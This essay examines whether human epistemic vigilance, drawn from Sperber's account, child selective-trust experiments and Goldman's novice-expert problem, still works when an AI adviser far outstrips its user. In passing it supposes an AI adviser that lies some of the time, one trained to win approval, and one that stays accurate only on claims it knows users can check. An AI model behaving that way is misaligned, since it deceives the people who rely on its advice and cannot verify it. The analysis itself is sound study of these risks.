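# Epistemic vigilance and advice from systems far smarter than us

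## What epistemic vigilance is and what a smarter adviser changes

Epistemic vigilance is the set of mental and social mechanisms people use to guard against being misinformed by others. Most of what people know comes from testimony, meaning what they hear or read from others rather than see or work out themselves. People have to be told their date of birth, for example, and few have measured the distance to the sun. They need to be selective about testimony because they would be easy to exploit if they believed all of it and would know very little if they believed none. Vigilance includes discounting a seller's praise and pausing over a claim that clashes with something they already know.

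*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gives the standard account, drawing on philosophy, linguistics, psychology and the social sciences. It deals with people advising other people, and some of the mechanisms it describes may not work on an AI system that knows more than its user or reasons better.

### Why listeners need a filter

In a conversation, the listener wants true and relevant information, while the speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener. The speaker does best by choosing whatever information is most likely to produce that effect, whether or not it is true. The two aims often coincide, as when parents teach their own children, but they also often diverge a little, and sometimes a lot.

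Yet people go on talking and listening. If listeners lost out on average, they would stop paying attention, and speakers would then have no reason to speak. Sperber and colleagues infer from the persistence of communication that listeners adjust their trust well enough for both sides to gain. This is a modest conclusion, since listeners could accept a fair number of false claims and still gain on average. Sperber had already argued in *An Evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation* (2001) that a significant proportion of the beliefs people get from one another are likely to be false, even when communication is working properly.

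Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, but it is compatible with a great deal of ordinary trust. The 2010 paper compares it to walking down a crowded street, where people pass within inches of strangers without worrying because they all keep some track of where the others are going. This monitoring is mostly unconscious, and it increases when somebody starts behaving oddly.

Listeners can filter claims only if they can understand a claim before believing it. Sperber and colleagues illustrate this with a dinner party. Barbara has asked Joan to bring champagne, Andy objects that champagne is expensive, and Barbara answers that Joan has money. Andy had thought Joan was an underpaid junior academic. He could readily agree if he took Barbara to mean that Joan has some money, but that is true of almost everyone and doesn't answer his objection. He instead understands her to mean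 that Joan can easily afford champagne, which he is free to doubt. Understanding requires a tentative "stance of trust", in which the listener works out what the remark would mean if it were worth believing. The listener then believes it only if vigilance turns up no reason against it.

Some of these reasons concern the source. A reliable informant has to be competent, meaning that she has genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that she intends to share it with this audience. Both vary with the topic and the occasion, so one might trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Tracking this takes effort, so people also rely on general impressions, which they form quickly. In an experiment by Willis and Todorov, participants who saw a face for a tenth of a second gave ratings of its trustworthiness that correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit.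 This shows that the impressions are stable, but not that they are accurate. An informant's track record is better evidence, and even three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before.

Other reasons concern the content. Understanding a sentence brings related beliefs to mind, so noticing a clash between them and the new claim takes almost no extra effort. This is called coherence checking. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that he is 22. Medical training takes many years, so you must give up either your belief about Gil's job or some of your confidence in Lucy. A speaker who expects her claim to fail this check can offer reasons for it. When Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend, Barbara mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. She expects Andy to accept this and infer that Steve may have a girlfriend there.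 Argument evaluation, the listener's judgement of whether the reasons support the claim, lets a speaker persuade people who would not take her word for it. Courts, peer review and professional examinations organise the same kinds of checking on a larger scale.

### Whether people believe by default

Not everyone accepts that listeners are this active. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held that God had given people a disposition to tell the truth and a matching disposition to believe what they hear. In the early 1990s the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues found experimental support for something similar. They told participants they would be learning words of Hopi, a Native American language, and showed them sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. On some trials they distracted the participants while the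 signal appeared. Distraction led participants to remember false sentences as true, which is what should happen if people accept a statement first and reject it only in a second step that distraction can block.

Sperber and colleagues reply that someone who speaks no Hopi can infer nothing from learning that a Monishna is not a star, so it would make sense to skip the effort of checking such a claim. They cite experiments by Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), who used a similar design with statements whose falsity would matter to a listener, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance. This is a good answer to Gilbert, but a novice listening to an expert often cannot tell what would follow if a claim were false, and so is in roughly the same position as the participants in the Hopi experiment.

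In *The Evolution of Testimony* (2013), Michaelian raises a different objection to the account, which is that people look out for deception but do not catch much of it. Across many experiments, people correctly tell lies from truths about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They also watch for the wrong signs. In a survey covering 75 countries, 64% of people said that liars look away, but of 46 studies that examined gaze, five found that liars look away more than truth-tellers, six found that they do so less, and 35 found no relationship. Even the four points above chance may come from a few liars bad enough for anyone to catch. Michaelian thinks the studies of children give the account little support, because the experimenters had usually either told the children which informant to distrust or let them see the errors.

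If listeners are this poor at detecting lies, something else must keep testimony reliable. Michaelian proposes that most speakers are honest most of the time because lying puts their reputation at risk, makes them feel bad, and requires them to keep an invented story coherent while suppressing the true one. Sperber replies in *Speakers Are Honest Because Hearers Are Vigilant* (2013) that speakers are honest largely because listeners are vigilant.

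Part of the disagreement is about what counts as vigilance. Michaelian accepts that people often discover lies afterwards, from physical evidence or third parties, and that this helps to deter liars, but he counts it as normal sensitivity to evidence rather than vigilance. The choice between the two explanations matters more when the speaker is not human. Guilt and mental strain are features of human speakers, but an AI system may have no counterpart to guilt, and the strain should lessen as ability grows. If Sperber is right that fear of exposure is the main reason speakers are honest, then honesty depends on listeners being able to expose a lie, which gets harder as the adviser becomes more capable than they are.

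### The premises behind the account

Early in the 2010 paper, Sperber and colleagues say that other people are in general "mistaken no more often than we are", since "we" and "they" refer to the same people. They conclude that we would benefit from relying on others' competence, even blindly, and that the major problem is others' interests and honesty. Michaelian borrows the point about how often others are mistaken to argue that vigilance towards competence probably contributes little.

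Read literally, that first premise holds for a smarter adviser, which is mistaken less often than the listener. But the premise relies on the two being about equally reliable, and they no longer are. Suppose the listener gets a yes-or-no question right 80% of the time, and an honest adviser does too, with independent errors. When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so the listener has good reason to look again. If the adviser is instead right 98% of the time, it is right in 92% of their disagreements. A conflict with the listener's beliefs, which used to be a useful warning about the adviser, is now mostly a sign that the listener is wrong.

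The premise about honesty still applies, and if anything it matters more. Suppose that one time in ten the adviser says the opposite of what it believes. About 26% of the 80% adviser's claims are then false, and fewer than a third of those are deliberate. Only about 12% of the 98% adviser's claims are false, but more than four-fifths of those are deliberate, because greater competence reduces honest mistakes but not lies. When the listener disagrees with the 98% adviser, the adviser is now right in only about 66% of cases. "Lie" may be too narrow a word, because Sperber and colleagues allow that an adviser can lack benevolence through indifference as well as malice. An AI system trained to win its users' approval could fail in that way without aiming to deceive them.

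The 2010 paper comes closest to discussing a machine adviser in its section on Google. People rely on Google's ranking of search results while knowing little about how it is produced. The authors think this reliance is not entirely blind, because people adopted the tool after finding that it worked and can still apply ordinary vigilance to the pages it finds. But applying that vigilance requires being able to judge the pages. When an AI system gives a direct answer on a subject the user cannot judge, the user can rely only on the system's record of past success.

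### Three ways of being smarter

"Smarter" runs together three advantages that can come apart.

An adviser may know more than the listener without being any smarter, as when a local gives a visitor directions. Coherence checking suffers here because the listener has few beliefs that a false claim could contradict. In *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, Kubsch (2026) applies epistemic vigilance to AI in science education and likewise argues that users can evaluate claims only against what they already believe. But a missing fact is often easy to confirm once someone has stated it. The visitor can check the local's directions by walking to the corner.

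An adviser may instead reason better from the same facts. A chess engine and its user work from the same position, but the engine finds moves whose purpose the user understands only much later, if ever. The difficulty is then in evaluating the argument, since a weaker reasoner can miss a flaw in a long chain of steps. But a strong reasoner can sometimes break an argument into steps small enough for a weaker one to follow, a remedy that isn't available when the adviser's advantage is superior knowledge.

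The remaining advantage is the ability to predict the listener. Barbara's remark about New York worked because she could guess what Andy would accept and what he would conclude from it. A good teacher has this ability, and so does a swindler, who may know far less chemistry than the chemist he is cheating. This ability threatens all of the listener's filters at once, because an adviser who can foresee which claims, reasons and tone of voice will get through can choose those, and the listener will notice nothing unusual.

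### Where AI is ahead of its users in late 2026

The gap is now plain in mathematics. Frontier AI systems have become "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems" (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). In a few months, AI or people relying heavily on it solved dozens of these problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. In mid-2025, the headline achievement had been matching the world's best secondary-school students.

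The largest batch came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had posed to its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% settle special cases. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average.

The mathematicians best placed to judge these results were also behind the model. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' first impressions, Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick of his own, which replaces a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. It appeared in the solutions to two problems that he says "could not be farther apart". This looks like an advantage in both knowledge and reasoning, since the model had the technique available and applied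 it in ways its originator had not. Mathematicians' understanding also lags behind the results, and in *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) refers to a future day when they will grasp the new ideas in all 372 papers.

The model made mistakes. Within days OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired fourteen others. Leech and colleagues call this rate of repair normal at the frontier of mathematics. The model also produced nothing on about 3,600 of the problems, but that hardly makes it less capable than its users, who had not solved them either.

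Results in other fields look more mixed. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) attributes to AI most of this year's increase in disclosed vulnerabilities in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used pieces of internet software, but only a small share of the increase in Firefox and Microsoft products. Kubsch cites two less favorable findings. In research proposals that a frontier model had drafted without access to the literature, 44.5% of the references were fabricated. Physicians who reviewed public chatbots' answers to patients' medical questions judged between 5% and 13% of the answers unsafe.

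Anyone with a search engine can discover that a reference does not exist, but a patient might not see the danger in a medical answer that a physician would judge unsafe. The patient might also well have done worse without the chatbot. A chatbot can be more competent than the patient and less competent than the doctor on the same question, so a competence gap has to be measured against a particular listener on a particular matter.

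None of this concerns the ability to predict how a listener will respond. A proof can convince a reader, or fail to, without its writer having to guess who the reader is.

### What it means for a filter to survive

A listener's filter has a true-acceptance rate, the share of true claims it lets through, and a false-acceptance rate, the share of false claims it lets through. The filter still works with a smarter adviser if the true-acceptance rate stays well above the false-acceptance rate. The figures below are invented, and the last column assumes that 90% of the adviser's claims are true.

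| Adviser and filter | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| A peer; listener checks against own beliefs | 85% | 30% | 96% |
| A smarter adviser; listener checks against own beliefs | 40% | 35% | 91% |
| A smarter adviser; listener accepts nearly everything | 98% | 96% | 90% |
| A smarter adviser; listener accepts what passes a test | 90% | 15% | 98% |

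The last column uses the odds form of Bayes' rule. The odds that an accepted claim is true equal the odds before filtering, multiplied by the rate at which the listener accepts true claims divided by the rate at which they accept false ones. With a peer, odds of 9 to 1 become about 25 to 1. For the listener who accepts nearly everything, the multiplier is about 1.02, so the odds barely change.

Still, 90% of that listener's beliefs are true, which may feel like good judgement but is due entirely to the adviser's reliability. If only half of the adviser's claims were true, about half of that listener's beliefs would be true, compared with about 86% of the claims accepted by the listener who applies a test. The share of true beliefs is therefore a poor measure of whether vigilance is working, at least while the adviser happens to be reliable.

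Kubsch draws a related distinction from signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling a signal from noise. Sensitivity is how well a person tells sound claims from unsound ones, and the criterion is how much trust they extend overall. A listener who becomes warier shifts the criterion and accepts fewer claims of both kinds. Only better sensitivity widens the gap between the two acceptance rates, so a listener in the second row of the table gains little from being told to be more careful.

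How large a gap counts as "well above" depends on how serious a mistake would be. A multiplier of three is plenty for choosing a film, but it may be far too small for deciding whether to have an operation when the adviser's honesty is in doubt.

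## How children judge informants who know more than they do

Young children are the best-studied example of people whose advisers are far more capable than they are. A four-year-old's parents know more than she does, reason better and can usually predict what she will believe. These are the three advantages that a smarter AI system could have over an adult. The child cannot check most of what her parents tell her about germs or the shape of the Earth. Yet children mostly end up with true beliefs about such things, and developmental psychologists have learned much about how they choose whom to believe.

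### The selective-trust experiment

Most of the evidence comes from one experimental design. In the version used in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007), a child watches a film of two women in different-coloured shirts. A man puts a familiar object, such as a brush, on the table and asks each woman to name it. One says "brush" and the other says "plate". After four familiar objects, he brings out objects preschoolers have no word for, such as part of a toilet or a garden sprinkler. Before each of these clips, the experimenter asks the child which woman they would like to ask for the name. The women then give different made-up names, such as "toma" and "gobi", and the experimenter asks the child which is right. A child with no preference would side with the accurate woman half the time.

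Clément, Koenig and Harris (2004), in *The ontogenesis of trust*, found that most four-year-olds sided with the informant who had been right before, while three-year-olds were less selective. Koenig and Harris (2005) tested 119 preschoolers and found that three-year-olds preferred a knowledgeable speaker to one who admitted not knowing the names of objects, but did not prefer an accurate speaker to one who got the names wrong.

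Pasquini and colleagues suspected that the younger children had simply lost track of who was who. They kept the women in the same seats, referred to them by shirt colour and added a fourth familiar object. They also varied how often each woman was right. This is how often 20 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds chose the name given by the more accurate woman:

| Accuracy of the two women | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
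|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 67% | 88% |
| 100% and 25% | 68% | 80% |
| 75% and 0% | 50% | 80% |

The three-year-olds seem to have distrusted anyone who made a single mistake, so they could not choose between the women when both had made one. The four-year-olds may have been counting errors, or they may have used two simpler rules, trusting people who are always right and distrusting people who are always wrong. A second experiment therefore compared a woman who was right 75% of the time with one who was right 25% of the time, so that neither rule applied. The four-year-olds still tended to accept the names given by the more accurate woman, though they showed no preference about whom to ask. Corriveau, Meints and Harris (2009) studied the younger group further by adding a neutral informant. Three-year-olds preferred her to an inaccurate informant but did not prefer an accurate informant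 to her, so they apparently take accuracy for granted and watch only for errors.

Pasquini and colleagues also showed the children a crayon box that turned out to hold candles, and asked what somebody who had not looked inside would expect to find. Eighteen children got every such question wrong, which suggests that they did not yet understand that people can hold false beliefs. They still favoured the more accurate woman more often than chance would predict. A listener can apparently identify the better informant without knowing why the other is wrong, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who has to judge an adviser whose workings they don't understand.

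Children's preference for the more accurate informant also lasts at least a week. In *Preschoolers continue to trust a more accurate informant 1 week after exposure*, Corriveau and Harris (2009) tested children immediately, a day later and a week later, without showing them the familiar objects again. Three-year-olds accepted the accurate woman's names 78% of the time at first and 67% after a week, while four-year-olds accepted them 80% and 78% of the time. In a second experiment, the researchers waited until the very end to ask which woman was better, in case the question had been reminding the children, and the children still preferred the accurate woman.

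The samples are small, but the result has held up across many of them. *The role of epistemic and social characteristics in children's selective trust* (Tong, Wang and Danovitch, 2020) pooled 88 experiments with children aged three to six and found a medium-to-large preference for the more knowledgeable informant. In an earlier review, *Children's Selective Trust* (Tong, Wang and Li, 2019), the median effect when children chose which name to accept was 0.61 standard deviations at three and 0.96 at four. The median fell to -0.17 in studies where the informants' social characteristics were also a factor, so which informant seems nicer or more familiar can cancel the effect of accuracy.

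The experiments measure whom children believe, but they don't test whether children benefit from believing that person. The researchers invented both "toma" and "gobi", so a child who sides with the accurate woman has not learned anything true. Reporting on a similar study, The New Daily (2023) remarked that five-year-olds are easier to mislead once you have won their trust.

The data of Pasquini and colleagues show signs of this. In one of their films, both women misnamed a familiar object, for example calling a shoe a truck or a nose. Eleven of the 92 children in the two experiments accepted one of the wrong names, usually the one from the woman with the better record. The researchers had also dropped six children who accepted a wrong name even though the other woman had just given the right one. Dropping them was a reasonable way to exclude children who weren't following the task, but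 it also removed the most credulous ones.

### Learning that informants can lie

Children are slower to guard against people who mislead them on purpose than against people who, like the women in these films, are wrong for no apparent reason. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already prefer information from a kind informant to information from a mean one. But children did not understand until four that a statement from somebody described as a liar was false. At around four, they also began to spot lies after hearing that the speaker meant to deceive them, and they improved at this until about six.

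Three-year-olds can keep trusting an informant who repeatedly misleads them. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes an experiment by Couillard and Woodward in which children had to find a sticker under one of two bowls. Before each guess, a woman pointed to the empty bowl. The experimenter had told the children that she was "tricky" and would keep the sticker if they guessed wrong. The children found out where the sticker had been after every round, but after ten rounds the youngest had still not learned to choose the other bowl, even though random guessing would have won them about half the stickers.

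One of three explanations Mascaro and Morin consider is that small children cannot stop themselves from following a confident adult. They cite two kinds of evidence against it. Five studies by Heyman and colleagues found no robust link between self-control and vigilance towards deception, and other research found that three-year-olds reject a statement that contradicts what they can see. The second kind of evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Dealing with conflicting information* (Ma and Ganea, 2010), children watched an adult hide a toy and then heard the adult name a different place. Most three-year-olds searched where the adult had said, while four- and five-year-olds went by what they had seen. Mascaro and Morin acknowledge that three-year-olds in this kind of task needed experience of the adult being unreliable before they rejected what the adult said.

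Two-year-olds contradict people and misname things as a joke, and 18-month-olds expect a true statement to correct someone's mistaken belief. This is evidence against another possibility, that three-year-olds cannot yet think of messages as false.

Mascaro and Morin prefer the explanation that three-year-olds have most of the necessary abilities but don't use them, because they expect people to tell the truth. Children this age are also very honest themselves. When they play hide-and-seek, they announce where they are going to hide. They will point at an empty box if asked, but it doesn't occur to them to do so to mislead an opponent. On this view, vigilance grows when children become more independent and spend more time with other children.

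If that is right, it matters for adults too. They know what a lie is, but they may not look for one from a source that has never visibly deceived them. According to *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, children begin at around five to mistrust informants whose interests oppose theirs, such as opponents in a competitive game. Other children often have a motive to mislead, but they are not much better at deceiving than their victims are at noticing. So children get most of their practice against deceivers of roughly their own ability, and it is unclear how much this practice would help against a far more capable one.

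### Robots and voice assistants as informants

Psychologists have also run selective-trust experiments with machines. The results depend on whether the child has to choose between a machine and a person or meets only one of them.

Children who have to choose between a robot and a human often trust the robot. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes an experiment, apparently the one by Stower and colleagues (2024), in which children preferred the robot or the human depending on which had been reliable. When both had been reliable, they tended to choose the robot. Younger children leaned more towards the robot and older ones towards the human, especially if the human had been accurate. In the study that The New Daily covered, children chose between an accurate robot and a woman who misnamed familiar objects. Five-year-olds tended to follow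 the robot, while three-year-olds did not. The results were the same when the researchers replaced the humanoid robot with a small truck-shaped one. The age trends in the two studies differ, but they are compatible if older children mildly prefer people and drop that preference when the person keeps making mistakes.

When children have only one informant, they tolerate mistakes more from a person than from a machine. Li and Yow (2024), in *Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant more*, showed 120 Singaporean children aged three to five either a robot or a human, who named familiar objects correctly or incorrectly. The younger children were more willing to accept new words from the inaccurate human than from the inaccurate robot. The older children did not make this distinction. Geng, Zeng and Huang (2025), in *Living in a digital ecology*, used a similar design with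 180 Chinese preschoolers, averaging just over four years old, and added a voice assistant. The children trusted the robot or voice assistant only if it had been accurate, but they trusted the human either way. Children may discount a single stranger's mistakes because they have years of good experience with people, but no such history with robots.

In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) had 168 children aged four to seven and 168 adults play a guessing game with a human or robot partner. In each of eight rounds, the partner suggested one of three names for an unfamiliar object, the participant chose one, and the game showed which was correct. The partner was right in the first four rounds and wrong in the last four.

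In the first round, before they knew anything about the partner, about 61% of the children followed the human's suggestion and 62% the robot's. Choosing at random among the three names would have matched the suggestion a third of the time. After one wrong answer a majority still followed the partner, but by the last round no more than a quarter did. Older children were more sceptical than younger ones throughout, and more sceptical than adults. When the partner gloated "ha ha I told you the wrong one", the children rejected its suggestions outright but the adults did not. Rejecting them was the better response, since a partner who is reliably wrong lets you rule out one name. The adults probably had less at stake in a children's word game, so this is weak evidence that vigilance declines after childhood, but it does suggest that people don't automatically become warier of machines as they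 grow up.

The evidence on chatbots is thinner. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian undergraduates whom they would consult in 30 situations. The students chose an adult 35% of the time and an AI such as ChatGPT 28% of the time, favouring AI for factual questions and humans for social and moral ones. Students who trusted people less were more likely to choose AI. The study measured preferences but gave the students no advice, so it did not test whether they could tell good advice from bad. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas also cite Brown and Gummerum (2025) for the finding that adolescents and adults apply vigilance to AI unevenly, often guided by how familiar or neutral it seems.

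The robots in the children's experiments followed scripts, and their superior knowledge consisted of a few invented words, so they were not really smarter than the children. The experiments show that children judge machines partly by accuracy, as they do people, but did not test how children judge a machine far smarter than they are.

### Claims that overlap with what the listener knows

Children filter what they are told fairly crudely, so their true beliefs must depend much on their situation. For one thing, adults constantly tell them things they already know. Every selective-trust experiment relies on this, because a child who couldn't name a brush would have no reason to doubt the woman who called it a plate. Michaelian fairly objects that experimenters let children see the errors, but children see plenty of errors in ordinary life too.

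At first, judging informants by their accuracy may not protect children far beyond what they already know. Two-year-olds are more likely to learn a new word for a familiar object from a speaker who has been accurate, but experiments described in *Children's selective trust in promises* found that they learned words for unfamiliar objects from accurate and inaccurate speakers alike. When children cannot check accuracy, they use other cues. In *The Quantity-Competence Presumption*, children relied more on informative statements they couldn't verify than on tautologies, which are always true. They then preferred the informative speakers as teachers of new words. This preference is fairly sensible because people learn little from tautologies, but it would be a poor rule for judging a chatbot, which can produce a detailed answer whether or not it is true.

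An adult knows some of what a much smarter AI system knows, so a lawyer can test it on cases she knows well. But when a child judges an adult informant, the names of brushes and sprinkler parts are about equally hard for the adult, so success with one is good evidence about the other. The questions on which the lawyer can check an AI tend to be easier than the ones for which she needs it, and the difference grows with the competence gap. Accuracy on the questions she can check is also weak evidence of honesty if the AI can tell which of its claims she is able to check.

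### More than one informant

A child usually has two parents, a teacher and other relatives to listen to, and the experiments suggest that children rely heavily on comparing informants when deciding whom to trust. Three-year-olds who kept trusting the tricky woman with the bowls can still choose the kinder of two informants. Kim and Spelke (2020), in *Learning from multiple informants*, found that four-year-olds tended to side with a group against a lone informant, but less so when they could see that the group had no good reason to agree.

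Adults can likewise put the same question to several AI systems. How much they gain depends on whether the systems make the same mistakes. Suppose two advisers each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will be wrong in about 1% of the cases where they agree. If half of each adviser's errors come from something they share, such as the same mistaken training data, the figure rises to about 6%. A child has a similar problem when both parents hold the same false belief, but she can also ask equally competent people outside the family. If every AI system good enough to answer a question was built in much the same way, an adult may have no equally competent outsider to ask.

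### Advisers who mean well

A three-year-old who is bad at detecting deception comes to little harm as long as the people around her rarely want to deceive her. Parents generally want their children to know which berries are poisonous, and they suffer too if the child gets it wrong. Trusting familiar people is therefore a good strategy, and small children follow it closely. In *Choosing your informant* (Corriveau and Harris, 2009), children aged three to five chose between a teacher from their preschool and a stranger. The older children, particularly the five-year-olds, trusted their teacher less after discovering that the stranger was more accurate, but the three-year-olds did not.

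When well-meaning adults decide to deceive children, they usually succeed. Many parents tell their children that Father Christmas is real, and the children believe it for years while relatives, shops and television confirm the story. The children are safe mainly because the lie is harmless, rather than because they can detect it.

Adults don't have the same grounds for assuming that an AI system means well. Its developers want it to be useful, but they also want people to keep using it, and they may not have succeeded in giving it the aims they intended. Children's ways of recognising goodwill can't safely be applied to AI systems either. A machine can apologise without effort or sacrifice, yet older children in the experiment by Flanagan and colleagues kept trusting a robot for longer if it said sorry after each wrong answer, even though it went on to be wrong every time.

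Children also catch up with their parents in knowledge. A ten-year-old can work out which things her parents told her when she was four were wrong, and parents know that she will. An adult whose AI advisers improve faster than he does may never learn enough to find their mistakes.

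## Judging an adviser by its track record

An adult who will never catch up with an adviser can still count how often it turns out to be right. The preschoolers who sided with the more accurate woman were doing something like this, but they could tell she was more accurate because they already knew what a brush was. A patient usually lacks the knowledge to check a specialist's past diagnoses, and so can judge them no better than the present one.

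### Goldman's novice and the two experts

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree when he has no prospect of becoming an expert himself. The question goes back to Plato's *Charmides*, in which Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig had concluded that laypeople who rely on experts do so blindly. Goldman agreed that a novice cannot test experts against his own opinions on the subject, because he has none or has no confidence in them. But he thought the novice could still find evidence about the experts, and he listed five sources:

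- the arguments the experts give for their own views and against each other's
- agreement from other experts
- appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- the experts' track records

Some of this evidence is easy to get. Goldman cites a study of cancer drug research in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023) point out in *Non experts* that the list closely resembles the mechanisms that the psychologist Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the 2010 account of epistemic vigilance, thinks people use anyway.

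Goldman suspected that track records might be the novice's best evidence, but checking an astronomer's past answers seems to require knowing astronomy. His solution is that a novice may be able to check a claim later even if he can't check it now. In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. If an astronomer's predictions of this kind keep coming true, the novice can infer that she has a way of knowing these things that he lacks, even if he never learns what it is.

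A driver who has no idea why his car won't start can still tell whether it starts after a mechanic has worked on it. Luck is a poor explanation for such a success when there were many possible answers. Picking the one effective medicine out of 10,000 by guesswork is about as likely as guessing right on thirteen yes-or-no questions in a row. Experts who prove themselves this way can then train and vouch for others, so a few good records can support trust in a much larger group.

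A novice can check an expert's track record without following the expert's reasoning, so in principle this method works however far ahead the expert is. That makes it the most promising of the five sources for a listener with a much smarter adviser.

### What a clean record is worth

A few striking successes can show that an adviser knows something, but finding out how often it is wrong takes many more checks. Suppose an adviser gives a wrong answer with probability p, independently each time. The chance that n checks turn up no errors is (1 − p)^n. If they turn up none, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

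In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this formula to surgeons reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They give it for series of more than 30 cases. The last column below assumes each check takes ten minutes.

| Checks, all correct | Upper bound on error rate | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|
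| 30 | 10% | 5 hours |
| 300 | 1% | 50 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5,000 hours |

A single mistake in 300 checks raises the upper bound on the adviser's error rate from 1% to about 1.6%. To be confident that the adviser errs less than once in 10,000 answers, a listener needs about two and a half years of full-time checking without finding a mistake.

The bound is close to a worst case, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that treating it as a best guess can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an adviser has passed 30 checks, and the alternative is a doctor who is wrong 6% of the time. A listener who takes the bound of 10% as the adviser's error rate will choose the doctor. But if he began by thinking every error rate equally likely, his estimate for the adviser should be about 3%. Prior knowledge can also raise the estimate above the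 bound. If the adviser has passed 300 checks, and the listener pools them with the record of a very similar system that got five of its last 100 answers wrong, his estimate is five in 400, or 1.25%, while the bound is 1%.

Even a good estimate of an adviser's reliability applies to the adviser rather than to any particular claim, so a listener who relies on it alone accepts false claims along with true ones. He can do better by keeping separate records for different subjects. Suppose half of an adviser's claims are about law, where it is right 95% of the time, and half are about medicine, where it is right 80% of the time. A listener who accepts only the legal claims accepts 54% of all the true claims and 20% of the false ones. But separate records are shorter. If he spreads 300 checks evenly over ten subjects, he has 30 for each, and the bound for each subject rises back to 10%.

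### From checked questions to unchecked ones

Judging an adviser by its track record assumes that the questions the listener hasn't checked resemble the ones he has. O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, gives the formal requirement that the trials be independent and the probability of error constant. An astronomer comes close to meeting it, because she calculates the eclipse of 2130 in much the same way as next year's. There are several reasons to doubt that a far smarter AI system would meet it.

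One problem with judging an adviser by its track record is that its most valuable advice is the hardest to check. Suppose nine-tenths of an adviser's answers are easy to check, and 0.2% of those are wrong. The other tenth are hard to check, and 20% of those are wrong. A listener who checks 300 easy answers has a better than even chance of finding no errors, and will then conclude that the error rate is at most 1%. The true rate is 2.2% overall and 20% on the hard questions, which are probably the ones he most wanted help with. If he had instead picked 300 answers at random and paid experts to check them all, he would almost certainly have found a mistake. But hiring experts is expensive, and it doesn't help if nobody can check the hard answers.

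Preventive advice is especially hard to judge by its results. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, gives the example of a mechanic who replaces your brake pads. If the new pads work well, you have evidence that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that you needed new ones. To find that out, you would have to assign a large sample of drivers to mechanics at random. The same problem arises when an AI system tells a healthy patient to start taking a drug, since a patient who stays well might have stayed well anyway.

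Grundmann thinks in *Experts* that track records help laypeople only in a few predictive sciences, such as astrophysics and chemistry, and not in biology, history, politics, mathematics or philosophy. Even in the predictive sciences, researchers often confirm their predictions in laboratories, and laypeople cannot understand the results. He probably excludes too many fields, since biologists make plenty of testable predictions and computers can check some mathematical proofs. But no event will ever let everyone see for themselves what caused a war or whether a policy was just.

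AI systems are uneven in ways that human experts are not. A mathematician who can solve open problems can nearly always cite a paper that exists, so her success with open problems is decent evidence that her citations are real. AI systems now solve open problems too, but one frontier model that drafted research proposals without access to the literature made up almost half of its references. A listener's sense of which questions are hard comes from experience with people, so it may mislead him about where an AI system will fail.

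*Evaluating expertise* contrasts treating an expert as a black box, judged only by past accuracy, with examining what makes the expert accurate, which gives a better idea of how far the expertise extends. A novice can understand roughly how astronomers calculate orbits, and so see why someone who is good at predicting eclipses should also be good at predicting the paths of comets. He has no comparable understanding of how a large AI system arrives at its answers, and its developers understand this only partly.

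New versions cause a different difficulty. If a user makes ten checks a week and the developer replaces the model every four months, he will have made about 170 checks of each version, enough for a bound of about 1.8%. Then he must start again or assume that the new model is at least as good. Goldman gives some support for this assumption, since he lets novices trust the trainees of proven experts, and a new model from the same developer is a little like a trainee. But a model that makes fewer errors overall can still make new ones, possibly on the questions where this user had learned to rely on the old model.

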